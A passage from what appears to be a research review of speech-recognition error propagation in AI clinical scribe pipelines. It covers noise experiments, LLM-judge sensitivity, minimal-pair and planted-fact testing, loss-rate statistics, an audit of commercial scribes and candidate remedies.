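|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.54% | 19.1% | 100% | 13.6% |
| Ambient noise, 15 dB | 17.25% | 20.2% | 93.0% | 27.2% |
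| Ambient noise, 10 dB | 18.02% | 26.1% | 92.7% | 25.7% |
| Ambient noise, 5 dB | 20.63% | 39.7% | 91.5% | 40.4% |
| Other speech, 10 dB | 30.00% | 37.5% | 91.5% | 78.7% |
| Other speech, 5 dB | 54.68% | 51.1% | 82.0% | 91.5% |

The mildest ambient noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, which most buyers would ignore, but the number of unsafe notes doubled from 37 to 74. Only 19 of the 272 triage labels changed, so at least 55 of the 74 unsafe notes had the same label as in the clean run. A hospital that monitored its scribe by looking for changed triage labels would have missed most of the unsafe notes.

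Competing speech was worse at every level. Even at 15 dB, 66.9% of the notes were unsafe. The recognizer tended to add words from the other speakers. At 5 dB, the noise caused 7.7% of patients to get a triage label that was not urgent enough.

The paper suggests that small changes to important words, such as negations, drive the harm from ambient noise. That fits the results at 5 dB, where the negation error rate had doubled, but it fits the mildest noise less well. There, consultations with a negation mismatch rose only from 52 to 55, while 37 more notes became unsafe. Some new negation errors may have gone uncounted because they occurred in consultations that already had one, but wrong numbers, missing symptoms and other errors probably explain much of the increase in unsafe notes.

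Error propagation is the hardest measure to interpret. It was 273 for the mildest ambient noise and 10.5 for the loudest competing speech, although the notes were far worse with the loud speech. The measure divides by the number of word errors added, and mild noise adds very few, so a modest number of changed claims gives a large ratio. Loud speech lowers the ratio by adding thousands of word errors that affect no claim.

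The ratio also looks too high to reflect only real changes in meaning. In a 1,500-word consultation, an increase of 0.71 points is about 11 word errors, which at 273 per 100 would produce about 29 new claim errors. A changed claim can count as two errors, a missing true claim and an added false one, but even 15 changed claims would be a lot for notes whose average score fell only from 4.62 to 4.45. Some of the counted errors may be the same claim in different words.

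The safety-critical error rate gives a similar reason for caution. With the mildest noise, 120 consultations gained a false critical flag, but the judge rated only 74 notes unsafe. Invented safety-critical content gets the lowest score on the judge's scale, so the two measures disagree on at least 46 consultations. A useful control would be to make harmless edits to the clean transcripts, such as deleting "the" a few times, and count how many flags change. Without this control, nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from lost meaning and how much from the language model wording its notes differently whenever its input changes slightly.

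### What the noise test can and cannot locate

The patients, words and software were the same in each pair, so the added noise must have caused the differences, apart from any leftover randomness. But the baseline notes were written from the recognizer's transcripts of clean audio, which already had a word error rate of 16.54%. The 13.6% of notes that were unsafe without added noise could therefore reflect errors by the recognizer, the language model or both. Notes written from the human transcripts would have separated these causes, but the researchers did not report any.

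The absolute rates depend on the judge and its instruction. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction to the reviewing models in their audit of commercial scribes, the share of suspected errors the models confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. With the same strict instruction, one family of models flagged 54.8% of the notes and another flagged 27.8%. Jiang and colleagues used one judge and one instruction throughout, so the doubling is more trustworthy than either of the two rates it compares.

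A judge that is stricter with good answers than with bad ones would make a damaging stage look less harmful than it is, even if the same judge is used throughout. *VākQA* found this uneven strictness in Gemini when it compared Gemini's scores with those of five native speakers.

The study also tested only one recognizer and one note-writing model, and its consultations were acted out. Another recognizer might fail on different words, and real patients interrupt, mumble and change their minds more than scripted ones do. The 37 extra unsafe notes show that word error rate can miss a serious problem, but they don't predict the number in a particular clinic.

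### A filter that demands exact quotations

Jiang and colleagues also tested a repair, in the two conditions with noise at 5 dB. It works in three steps:

1. A model drafts the note and attaches a word-for-word quotation from the transcript to each safety-relevant field. It reasons from a cleaned-up copy of the transcript but must quote from the raw one.
2. The same model, in the role of a verifier, checks the draft against the raw transcript. It may remove unsupported content but may not add any.
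3. An ordinary program discards every quotation that does not appear exactly in the raw transcript. If a high-stakes field has no quotation left, the program empties it.

The share of unsafe notes fell from 91.5% to 71.0% with competing speech and from 40.4% to 33.5% with ambient noise. The safety-critical error rate fell from 92.3% to 83.8% with competing speech and from 66.2% to 51.8% with ambient noise. The filter therefore removed some of the language model's inventions. The third step is attractive because a plain text search rejects any quotation that isn't in the text it searches.

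Most of the damage in the competing-speech condition remained, as expected, because the note can still quote a false statement in the transcript exactly. In terms of stage substitution, the filter repairs part of the note-writing stage but not the damage caused by the recognizer. Error propagation also hardly changed.

The filter removes invented statements but also makes notes less complete. When it empties an allergy field, a later reader may assume the patient has no allergies. The judge's scale penalises a missing warning sign, but language-model judges are poor at noticing omissions, so the measured benefit may be somewhat too large. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off, but they did not report how the filter affects notes from clean audio, which contain fewer inventions to remove and more true statements to lose.

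### Spoken minimal pairs

Fact tracing and substitution both need a reference transcript or a list of facts for each recording, which takes hours of human work. Testers can find many faults with less work by writing the transcript or list before they make the recording.

A spoken minimal pair is two recordings that differ in one word that changes the meaning. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "send a package to fifteen Oak Street", which an agent may hear as "fifty". Other pairs are "I see a rash" and "I don't see a rash"; "hypothyroidism" and "hyperthyroidism"; and "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" in reply to the same question. A tester records both versions in the same voice and runs them through the pipeline.

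The pipeline should get credit only when it gets both recordings in a pair right. A recognizer that always writes "fifty" gets half of the recordings right but none of the pairs. One that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right. Pair scoring therefore exposes a recognizer that relies on which phrase is more common. For the same reason, each word should appear where it is the less likely choice. For example, the test could use "fifteen" with a drug that doctors usually prescribe at 50 mg.

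The text saved after each stage shows where a pair fails. If the recognizer writes "fifty" for both recordings, it has lost the difference. If it writes both words correctly but the note has 50 mg twice, a later stage lost it.

Korean has many natural pairs because many of its word parts are a single written syllable. Jung and Choi collected 1,206 cases in which the recognizer's transcript differed from the correct question by exactly one character. In one of them, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became a question about the "first" dynasty. A small Qwen model scored 0.647 on these transcripts and 0.819 on the correct versions of the full set of questions. The two sets differ, so the gap only roughly measures the effect of a one-character error.

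When the recording leads to an action, the test should continue until the action is complete. In a worked example, Ivry and colleagues replace the word "fifteen" with silence and leave the rest intact. The agent can no longer know the house number, so the right response is to ask. It fails if it guesses, even if it guesses 15. It also fails if it sends a package to the wrong address and later cancels the order, even though the database would end in the correct state. The same agent handles the original and altered recordings in separate, fresh conversations, and the simulated caller follows the same rule for replies, so that only the audio differs. Ivry and colleagues propose this method but have not yet tested it on real agents.

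### Planted facts

A longer recording can contain planted facts, which are critical details that a tester has written into the script. Researchers already use scripted consultations to test AI scribes. In a study summarised by NEJM Clinician, a team led by the US Veterans Health Administration recorded five simulated primary care visits and gave the same recordings to 11 AI scribes and three human clinicians. To make the task harder, they used speakers with accents in two visits, a noisy setting in one, and masks on both people in one. Six raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

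That design compares products fairly, but a general quality score can't show where an error occurred. A tester who plants specific facts can search for them in each saved text. The trade report *Clinical AI scribes face speech variability test* describes a 2025 simulation in Bristol that tested a single scribe and varied how patients communicated, their accents and their speech impairments. If a tester planted the same facts in each version, any difference in which facts survived would point to the way of speaking.

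The facts should be hard to guess. A language model may fill in the usual dose of a common drug even if the recognizer missed it, and the test would then count a correct guess as a preserved fact. It helps to use unusual doses, to have patients deny symptoms that the rest of their story suggests, and to vary the answers so that only half the patients are allergic to penicillin. Each fact should come up only once, unless the tester wants to measure how often repetition prevents its loss.

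A tester can also plant facts at different points in the pipeline. If an allergy spoken in the recording is missing from the note, but the same sentence typed into the transcript reaches the note, the recognizer caused the loss. If the typed sentence is missing too, the normalizer or the language model dropped it, and inserting it after normalization shows which.

The results depend heavily on which facts the tester chose to plant. A pipeline that preserves 95% of planted facts may preserve more of the facts in ordinary consultations, because planted facts are deliberately difficult, or fewer, because actors tend to speak clearly.

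### Checking a normalizer for collisions

Testing chosen pairs, such as "2.5 mg" and "25 mg", catches only the collisions somebody has thought of. To find others, a developer can run the normalizer over a large archive of old transcripts and group the originals that produce the same output. Any group containing different originals is a possible collision, and finding it doesn't require anyone to listen to the audio.

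Most of the groups will be harmless, such as one containing "analyse" and "analyze". The developer can sort them so that a person first reads the groups whose members differ in a digit, a decimal point, a unit or a negating word. "No, pain at night" and "No pain at night" would appear near the top if the software also gave priority to differences in a comma after "no".

The check should cover all the normalizing steps in the order they run, because steps that seem safe separately can lose meaning when combined. Suppose one step replaces full stops with spaces, and a later step joins digits separated by a space. On its own, the first step turns "2.5 mg" into "2 5 mg", which is still different from "25 mg". The second step, on its own, changes neither "2.5 mg" nor "25 mg". When the two steps run in order, they turn "2.5 mg" into "25 mg".

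A normalizer can also be wrong without any collision. If it moved every decimal point one place to the right, "2.5 mg" would become "25 mg" and "25 mg" would become "250 mg". Different doses would stay different, but all would be ten times too high. A second test catches this kind of error. The developer generates numbers, has a simple program spell them out in words, runs the words through the normalizer and compares the result with the original number. Pairing 10,000 numbers with five units gives 50,000 test cases, each with a known answer.

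This method suits programs that give the same output every time. A language model that rewrites text can word one fact in several ways, so the tester has to compare meanings instead of strings, and those judgments are uncertain. The method also doesn't work for speech recognizers, because no two recordings are identical. Testers can use spoken minimal pairs instead.

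## How many cases, and what standard of judging, does a loss rate need?

If a tester plants 300 facts in recordings and all of them reach the final notes, the pipeline may still lose 1% of such facts. The judge's instructions can matter more than the number of cases, as they did in Fox and colleagues' audit of commercial scribes.

### When a test finds no losses

Suppose that a pipeline loses each fact with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n facts all survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the loss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

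(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 facts is lost, the upper limit on the loss rate is 1%. A single loss raises that limit to about 1.6%. A pipeline with a true loss rate of 0.1% would lose none of 300 facts about three times in four, but it takes 3,000 facts without a loss to show that the rate is no higher than 0.1%.

Drug safety researchers use this rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a reviewer notices only half of the losses, 300 apparently clean facts are consistent with a loss rate as high as about 2%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 facts are doses, the upper limit for doses is about 10%.

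Some important facts are rare in ordinary speech. Tran and colleagues found 76 clinically meaningful sounds, such as "mm-hm", in 36 consultations. At that rate, collecting 300 would take about 142 similar consultations, or 64 hours of audio. Only six of the 76 were "uh-uh", so collecting 300 of those would take about 1,800 consultations. These estimates are rough because the consultations involved only five clinicians, and the patients were all aged 50 to 80.

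### Checking more of the critical facts

A tester can save time by oversampling critical facts, which means checking a larger share of them than of the other facts. The tester then needs to reweight the overall loss rate, as in this constructed example.

| Kind of fact | Share of facts in ordinary visits | Facts checked | Facts lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (doses, allergies, denials) | 5% | 400 | 20 | 5% |
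| Other | 95% | 400 | 4 | 1% |

The tester lost 24 of 800 facts, or 3%, but that figure describes a sample in which half the facts are critical. To estimate the rate in ordinary visits, the tester multiplies each loss rate by that group's usual share and adds the results:

0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.2%

A random sample of 800 facts would have included only about 40 critical ones and perhaps two critical losses. Oversampling critical facts gives a much better estimate of their loss rate and a slightly worse estimate of the overall rate, whose margin of error rises from about 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points. The report should give both rates, because readers can't tell from the 1.2% average that the loss rate for critical facts is 5%.

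The weights have to come from a random sample of ordinary visits. Reweighting also assumes that the critical facts in the test are about as hard to transcribe as those in real visits, but planted facts may be easier or harder.

### Facts from the same consultation

Facts from one consultation share a speaker, a room and a microphone, so if the recognizer loses one, it is more likely to lose others. A common approximation for the number of independent facts that a sample is worth is

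effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of facts per consultation, and ρ measures how strongly losses within a consultation are linked, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all facts are kept or all are lost). If ρ is 0.1, 300 facts from ten consultations are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and a test that finds no losses is still consistent with a loss rate of up to about 4%. The same number of facts from 150 consultations is equivalent to about 273 independent ones, which lowers the limit to 1.1%. A test with no losses provides no estimate of ρ, so it is safer to use many consultations with different speakers.

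In the audit by Fox and colleagues, one reviewer upheld 9.3% of 1,295 suspected errors from 87 consultations. If the errors were independent, the 95% interval would be 7.9% to 11.1%. To allow for errors in the same consultation being related, the researchers also drew whole consultations at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the share 10,000 times. This gave an interval of 6.0% to 12.9%, more than twice as wide, so the 1,295 suspected errors gave about as much precision as 270 independent ones would.

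### An audit of 565 notes

In the audit, published in August 2026, Fox and colleagues put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. Of the consultations, 57 were recorded British ones with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and 40 were written by the researchers. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation in different formats, and the others produced one each. One consultation was missing for A and B, so the total was 565 notes.

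The researchers counted errors in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to review.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared the 5,898 suspected errors with the full note and transcript. Their instruction was to reject an error if they could reasonably defend the note, and to reject it when in doubt.
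3. GPT-5.4 decided the cases on which they disagreed.

This process upheld at least one finding in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). It upheld 618 findings in total, but several searches could find the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors. One note halved a dose of paracetamol. Another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

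The 31.3% rate depends on the mix of consultations and products. The rate was 43.4% for the British recordings and 13.5% for the smallest group of written scenarios. Weighting the four sources of consultations equally would lower the overall rate to about 26%, while weighting the three products equally would raise it to about 35%. None of the products had access to a patient record. Excluding the invented names, sexes and dates that a record might have prevented lowers the rate to 24.8%.

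The count leaves out any error that the twelve searches missed, and nobody checked the 7,780 that Claude rated as unimportant. The audit also has no notes written by clinicians, so it doesn't show whether scribes make more errors than the doctors they assist.

### How the instruction changed the count

To test the effect of the instruction, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 reassess the 1,295 suspected errors in 115 of the notes. The new instruction was to uphold an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same.

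| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Under the lenient instruction, Claude upheld every error it had upheld before and 902 more. Adding a second reviewer and a tiebreaker to the strict review made almost no difference. The choice of model mattered more, as it did for Ellis and colleagues' judge, but far less than the instruction.

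The two instructions define an error differently, so neither gives the true rate. For example, the strict review upheld 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%. The instruction also affected how the products compared. The share of suspected errors upheld varied 4.5-fold between products under the strict review but only 1.2-fold under the lenient one, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks.

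Across the whole audit, the strict review upheld 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected inventions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a model classified ten as rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A tester therefore has to decide whether an allergy that appears in the treatment plan but not in the allergy list counts as an omission.

Fox and colleagues cite two studies by scribe companies in which the method of judging also had a large effect. In one, the share of notes flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers accepted reasonable clinical inferences. In the other, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, compared with 6.2% for clinicians working unaided.

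### The clinicians' blind checks

Two clinicians checked samples of the suspected errors without knowing which ones the models had upheld. A physician co-author judged 20 of 21 upheld errors genuine (95%, interval 77% to 99%). An independent clinician judged 12 of 12 genuine, but with so few cases the interval is 76% to 100%, so nearly one in four upheld errors could still be false.

The samples also included 13 errors that the models had rated as highly important but rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 genuine, which suggests that their standard was closer to the lenient one and that 31.3% is too low.

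However, the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 errors they saw, and the researchers had not planted any false ones. Nearly all the errors may have been real, or clinicians may tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. The two saw different samples, so nobody can calculate how often they would agree with each other. In a separate 2026 study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on whether flagged errors were real (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

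In an earlier check, the physician author reviewed ten rejected omissions, considered eight of the rejections fair and could not judge the other two. This check doesn't give an error rate for the rejections either, because the researchers deliberately included the most doubtful cases. Most of the items also showed only part of the note.

### What the audit can say about upstream loss

How well the audit detects recognition errors depends on its reference transcripts. People made the transcripts for the British recordings. *PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022) describes transcribers with clinical experience who listened to the doctor and patient on separate channels. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* nevertheless reports garbled passages in these transcripts and attributes them to speech recognition, which is hard to reconcile with the account in *PriMock57*.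 Whatever caused the garbling, a correct note can appear wrong when it is compared with a garbled transcript.

The other consultations had no original recordings, so the researchers had a synthetic voice read the text aloud. The text is an exact reference for the audio, but the synthetic speech is probably easier to recognize than speech in a clinic.

Only Scribes B and C received audio. Scribe A received the transcript as text, so its own speech recognition can't explain the failures in 21.3% of its notes. Those failures include 53 findings in which the note left out a diagnosis the doctor had stated. The audit is good evidence that scribes can lose information after transcription.

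The audit doesn't establish whether speech recognition caused the higher rates of Scribes B (40.4%) and C (42.3%), because the products also use different language models and note formats. Scribe C changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an antihistamine, and a temperature of 37°C to 13.7°C. Both look like recognition errors, but a language model could also have made them. A tester would need the scribe's internal transcript or a stage substitution test to find out.

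The researchers saw one loss that began with the audio. When they trimmed silences from a recording to save time, a scribe substituted a different drug, an error they classed as critical. They then played all the recordings unaltered and at normal speed. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it is a good reason to include audio processing in a pipeline test.

### What to publish with a loss rate

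NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but Fox and colleagues point out that its guidance sets no standard for calculating one. A useful report of an error rate would include at least the seven items in the table, which are filled in for Fox and colleagues' audit.

| What to state | In the audit by Fox and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Source | Transcripts of 142 acted, simulated or written consultations; two products received audio and one received text |
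| Unit counted | Notes with at least one verified failure: 177 of 565 |
| Definition of harm | Errors that reviewers did not consider clinically immaterial; a separate severity scale rated 476 of 617 as critical |
| Judge | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits; clinicians checked 33 of the 618 findings |
| Instruction | Reject the error if the note is defensible, or if in doubt |
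| Interval | 27.0% to 35.6%, calculated by resampling whole consultations |
| Versions and dates | Named models for the judges but no version numbers for the scribes; notes from June and August 2026 |

The definition of harm needs to be in writing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that when two models graded the severity of the same 171 possible errors without written criteria, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.18. With written criteria, it was 0.66, although the researchers had also changed one of the models and the set of errors. A narrow definition can make a product look better than it is. Fox and colleagues cite a company that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information but counted only major or critical gaps as failures.

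The interval shows whether a test was large enough for its purpose. The 115-note sample gave a rate of 27.8%, close to the full audit's, but its interval ran from 20.5% to 36.6%. A hospital could use a test of that size to roughly estimate one scribe's error rate, but not to choose between two scribes whose rates differ by ten points.

The interval also leaves out some uncertainty. The researchers ran their review only once, with settings that allow a model to give different answers to the same question, so they don't know how much the rate would change on a second run. They had no version numbers for the scribes. Companies update scribes often, so a buyer can't tell whether the product on sale today is the one the researchers tested.

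## What reduces the loss in a working system?

If a speech recognizer drops the "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash", a system can reliably restore it only by returning to the audio or asking someone who knows the answer. Any correction made from the text alone is a guess. The table sorts the main remedies by whether they use information beyond the text and lists which ones researchers have tested from the source to the final output.

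| Remedy | Can it restore a missing "don't"? | Tested end to end? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger language model | Only by guessing | Yes, on spoken questions |
| Correction from text alone | Only by guessing | Once, on multiple-choice questions |
| Correction with the audio | Yes, if the corrector hears it | No, only on transcripts |
| Model that takes audio directly | Yes, if the model hears it | Yes, on questions, commands and some consultations |
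| Confidence scores | No, a missing word has no score | No, only on transcripts |
| Second recognizer | Yes, if it hears the word | No, only on transcripts |
| Clarifying questions | Yes, if the system suspects a gap | Yes, with simulated users |
| Keeping and linking the audio | Yes, if someone plays it | Only indirectly, through transcriptionists who replayed dictations |

### A stronger language model

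Replacing the language model is often the easiest upgrade. To measure how much it helps, Jung and Choi had a synthetic voice read 1,500 Korean questions, added noise at seven levels and transcribed the results with Whisper. Four language models then answered each question using its transcript and a written passage.

With correctly written questions, the four models' F1 scores ranged from 0.663 to 0.870. When the speech was 5 dB louder than the noise, all four kept about 96% of their score. In the heaviest noise, 10 dB louder than the speech, they kept only about 67%, and the best model scored 0.586, below the weakest model's 0.663 with correct text.

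Jung and Choi also added a sentence to the prompt to warn the model that the question might contain recognition errors and ask it to infer what the speaker meant. This changed the F1 score, averaged over the noise levels, by less than 0.01 for three models and lowered it by 0.037 for the fourth. The warning doesn't identify which word is wrong, so it may lead the model to reinterpret questions that contained no errors.

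The test was easier than a clinic in two ways. The passage was always intact, so a model could use it to work out a damaged question. A scribe's language model usually has no clean copy of the conversation. The test also used synthetic speech, which is easier to transcribe than natural speech. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), a cascade's accuracy on facts stated in the audio fell from 100% on synthetic speech to 72.3% on natural speech, partly because the recognizer wrote "Ontario" for "Monterey".

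### Correcting the transcript

Some pipelines have a language model correct the transcript before anything else uses it. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 191 simulated consultations from Nigeria, Britain and the United States. Correction helped weak recognizers most. On the British recordings, Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the word error rate of Microsoft's recognizer from 18.4% to 12.2%. Gemini's own transcripts of the American recordings were already the most accurate, and when it corrected them, the error rate rose from 6.2% to 9.8%.

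The corrector fixed about two thirds of the wrong medical terms that differed from the right ones by only a few characters, such as "fexifenadine" for the antihistamine fexofenadine. It did poorly when the wrong term was also a real one, such as when metformin, a diabetes drug, was confused with warfarin, a blood thinner. These errors most need correction, because a reader would probably notice a misspelling anyway.

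Word error rate can hide this problem. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected Whisper's transcripts of the British consultations, the word error rate fell from 16.8% to 13.7%, but the error rate on medical terms rose from 9.6% to 10.6%. That rise is small compared with the variation between consultations, and all these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, separate the good a corrector does from the harm:

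fall in word error rate = (words repaired − words damaged + insertions removed) / N

N is again the length of the reference transcript, and the last term is negative if the corrector adds more words than it removes. A corrector that repairs 20 words and damages 20 others leaves the error rate unchanged, even if the damaged words include a drug and its dose.

In one study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to correct its own transcripts of Russian speech and English medical dictation. Without the audio, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the transcripts that had been error-free, compared with 1% to 3% when it also had the audio. Some of these errors only changed spelling, but one turned "loss of hair" into "loss of hearing".

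In another recording, the speaker dictated oxiconazole, an antifungal drug, and Whisper wrote "oxyconosol". The text-only corrector changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid. "Oxyconosol" isn't a drug, so a reader might have checked it, but "oxycontin" looks like a normal prescription. When given the audio, Gemini wrote the right name.

With access to the audio, Gemini also became more cautious and left "forxa" uncorrected, while the text-only version corrected it to Forxiga, a diabetes drug. The two versions had different instructions, so the comparison isn't exact. Voxtral, a model that rarely edits, didn't show the same pattern. Not all text-only correctors do so much damage. In O'Kane and colleagues' surgical dictations, GPT-5 removed 51 clinically significant errors and added four.

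Developers can also limit what a corrector may write. *Graph-Based Phonetic Error Correction of Noisy ASR* (2026) describes a system that considers only replacements that sound like the words in the transcript. This should prevent many fluent but invented corrections, but it can't determine whether the speaker said "hypothyroidism" or "hyperthyroidism", because the two words sound so similar.

*MedSpeak* (Song, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gave a transcript corrector related medical terms and lists of words that sound alike. The corrector then answered 93.4% of spoken medical questions correctly, compared with 83.7% without the extra information. Better transcription probably explains only part of the gain, because the word error rate fell only from 3.6% to 3.0%. The full system also beat the 92.5% that a trained model scored with perfect transcripts, so the added terms may have helped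 it answer the questions as well as correct the transcripts. The test used synthetic speech and written answer options, and its questions came from the same collections as the training questions.

A corrector that rewrites for readability can both fix and introduce errors in transcripts from the same set of recordings. In *AI_LectureNote* (2026), a pilot study of medical lectures in Korean and English, post-processing corrected "Annihilation" to "Inhalation" in a lecture on anthrax. In a lecture on cancer drugs, it confused two drug classes, antimetabolites and alkylating agents.

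### Models that take audio directly

A model that takes audio can use sounds that a transcript would lose. Jung and Choi compared Whisper and a Qwen2.5 language model with Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio model built on a similar language model. The audio model's F1 score was 0.037 higher on clean speech, 0.112 higher in the heaviest noise, and 0.058 higher on average across the seven noise levels.

Avoiding the transcript explains at most part of the audio model's gain. On clean speech, the audio model scored 0.850, while the cascade's language model scored 0.819 even when given the correct text of the question, so the audio model was probably better at the task itself. Its score also fell to 0.630 at the worst noise level.

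Billa found the opposite pattern in February 2026. When background voices were as loud as the speaker, the main cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the task. On sentiment and common-sense questions, the audio models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points. On sentiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash was two points ahead of the cascade in quiet conditions but 5.6 points behind with the background voices.

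*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Jung, Choi and others, June 2026) also used background voices, and the audio models usually did better than the cascades. At the same noise level, the larger audio model got 55.3% of the commands for a smart-home product exactly right, compared with 44.8% for its cascade, and was about a fifth faster. Both studies that favour audio models used Qwen2.5-Omni, which Billa did not test, so the disagreement may be due to the choice of model.

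The June study found less consistent gains on exact details. In one recording, the cascade's recognizer transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", while the audio model correctly interpreted it as a request for less heat. But in the same study, an audio model replaced "rap" with "rock". An audio model can interpret the general request correctly and still get a drug name or a house number wrong.

Billa's other experiments suggest why some audio models behave like cascades. When he removed the part of two models' internal signals that predicts text, their accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Removing a random part of the same size lowered the accuracy of one of them, Ultravox, by only four points on sorting news stories. These models appear to build something like a transcript internally, and they can presumably lose a "don't" while doing so.

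Newer models differ greatly. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) describes a test of 354 conversations in ten languages, in which a model must remember facts, follow earlier instructions and keep track of corrections. A response passes only if it meets every requirement. For the last column, the model transcribed the user's speech itself and then worked from that text.

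| Model | Correct transcript | Audio | Its own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9% | 60.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0% | 54.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 50.0% | 54.4% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 64.0% | 32.4% | 58.6% |

Muse-Spark was the best of these models with text and the worst with audio. Its score rose by 26 points when it transcribed the speech first, mostly because of the transcripts of earlier turns. Qwen3.8 lost almost nothing on average with audio, but only because gains elsewhere offset its failure on about 12% of the memory requirements that it had met with text. Only the English speech came from people, so the results for the other languages may be too favourable.

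The clinical evidence is also mixed. *DASHA* (2026) tested systems on consultations in which speakers switch between languages, including Indian languages. Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.6 for extracting medical conditions from the audio, while the best cascade scored 34.9. The score measures word overlap with a reference answer, and the two systems used different language models. *The Beyond Transcription Challenge* (2026) reports that cascades generally write better clinical notes than audio models, at least among small models that anyone can download. However, audio models can detect things that a transcript rarely records. The model in *SpeechMedAssist* (2026) usually detected a patient's cough, which the cascades missed.

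Without a transcript, a reviewer can't easily tell whether a false statement in the note came from mishearing the patient or from writing the note badly, and can't search the conversation for a symptom. A transcript from a separate speech recognizer may not match how the audio model interpreted the speech. Billa instead tried to decode text from inside Ultravox, an audio model, but only about a third of the decoded words and word pieces appeared in the correct transcript. A language model given the decoded text judged sentiment correctly 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, while Ultravox itself was correct 84% of the time.

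A reviewer also can't assume that an audio model will abstain when the recording doesn't contain the answer. The audio model in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* answered more than 90% of the questions that couldn't be answered from the recording. When instructed to abstain, it still answered more than 70% of them.

### Confidence scores and second opinions

Speech recognizers can give each word a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A pipeline could pass these scores on so that a language model treats doubtful words carefully or an editor highlights them. But only words in the output get scores. If a recognizer drops "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash", the missing word has no score, and the remaining words may all have high scores because they were clear in the audio.

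Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested the confidence scores of nine speech recognizers on 90 English recordings. The transcripts were missing 7,489 words, which they had to leave out of the analysis because a missing word has no score. Low confidence identified 36% to 64% of the other errors, depending on the recognizer, and about half the words it flagged had been transcribed correctly. These figures are optimistic, because they chose the best cut-off for each transcript after seeing which words were wrong.

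Highlighting doubtful words didn't help people either. In the same study, 36 participants corrected German transcripts while listening to the audio once. They reduced the word error rate by 47% without highlighting, 48% with a moderate amount and 45% with a lot. Participants who could replay the doubtful passages might have benefited more.

A second recognizer can reveal a word that the first one dropped if it transcribes that word correctly. How much this helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each drops 1% of negations. If their errors are independent, both will drop the same negation in one of every 10,000 cases. If noise such as a cough or a slammed door makes the second recognizer miss half of the negations that the first one missed, both will drop the same negation in one of every 200 cases.

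*PersianVox* (2026) cites earlier work showing that two common types of recognizer make largely uncorrelated errors, and it uses agreement between them to choose reliable training data. *HALAS* (2026) uses disagreement among recognizers to find recordings likely to produce invented text. *Sommelier* (2026) keeps a word if at least two of three recognizers agree on it and otherwise uses Whisper's version. These are all methods for preparing data, and a live system would need more computation for every extra recognizer.

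In *Pisets*, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) compared disagreement between recognizers and Whisper's own confidence as ways to find errors in seven Russian lecture recordings. Disagreement had no reliable advantage. Flagging about 5% of the words caught 35% of the errors, but the count again excluded missing words, which a second recognizer should be better at finding. Seven recordings are also too few to settle the question.

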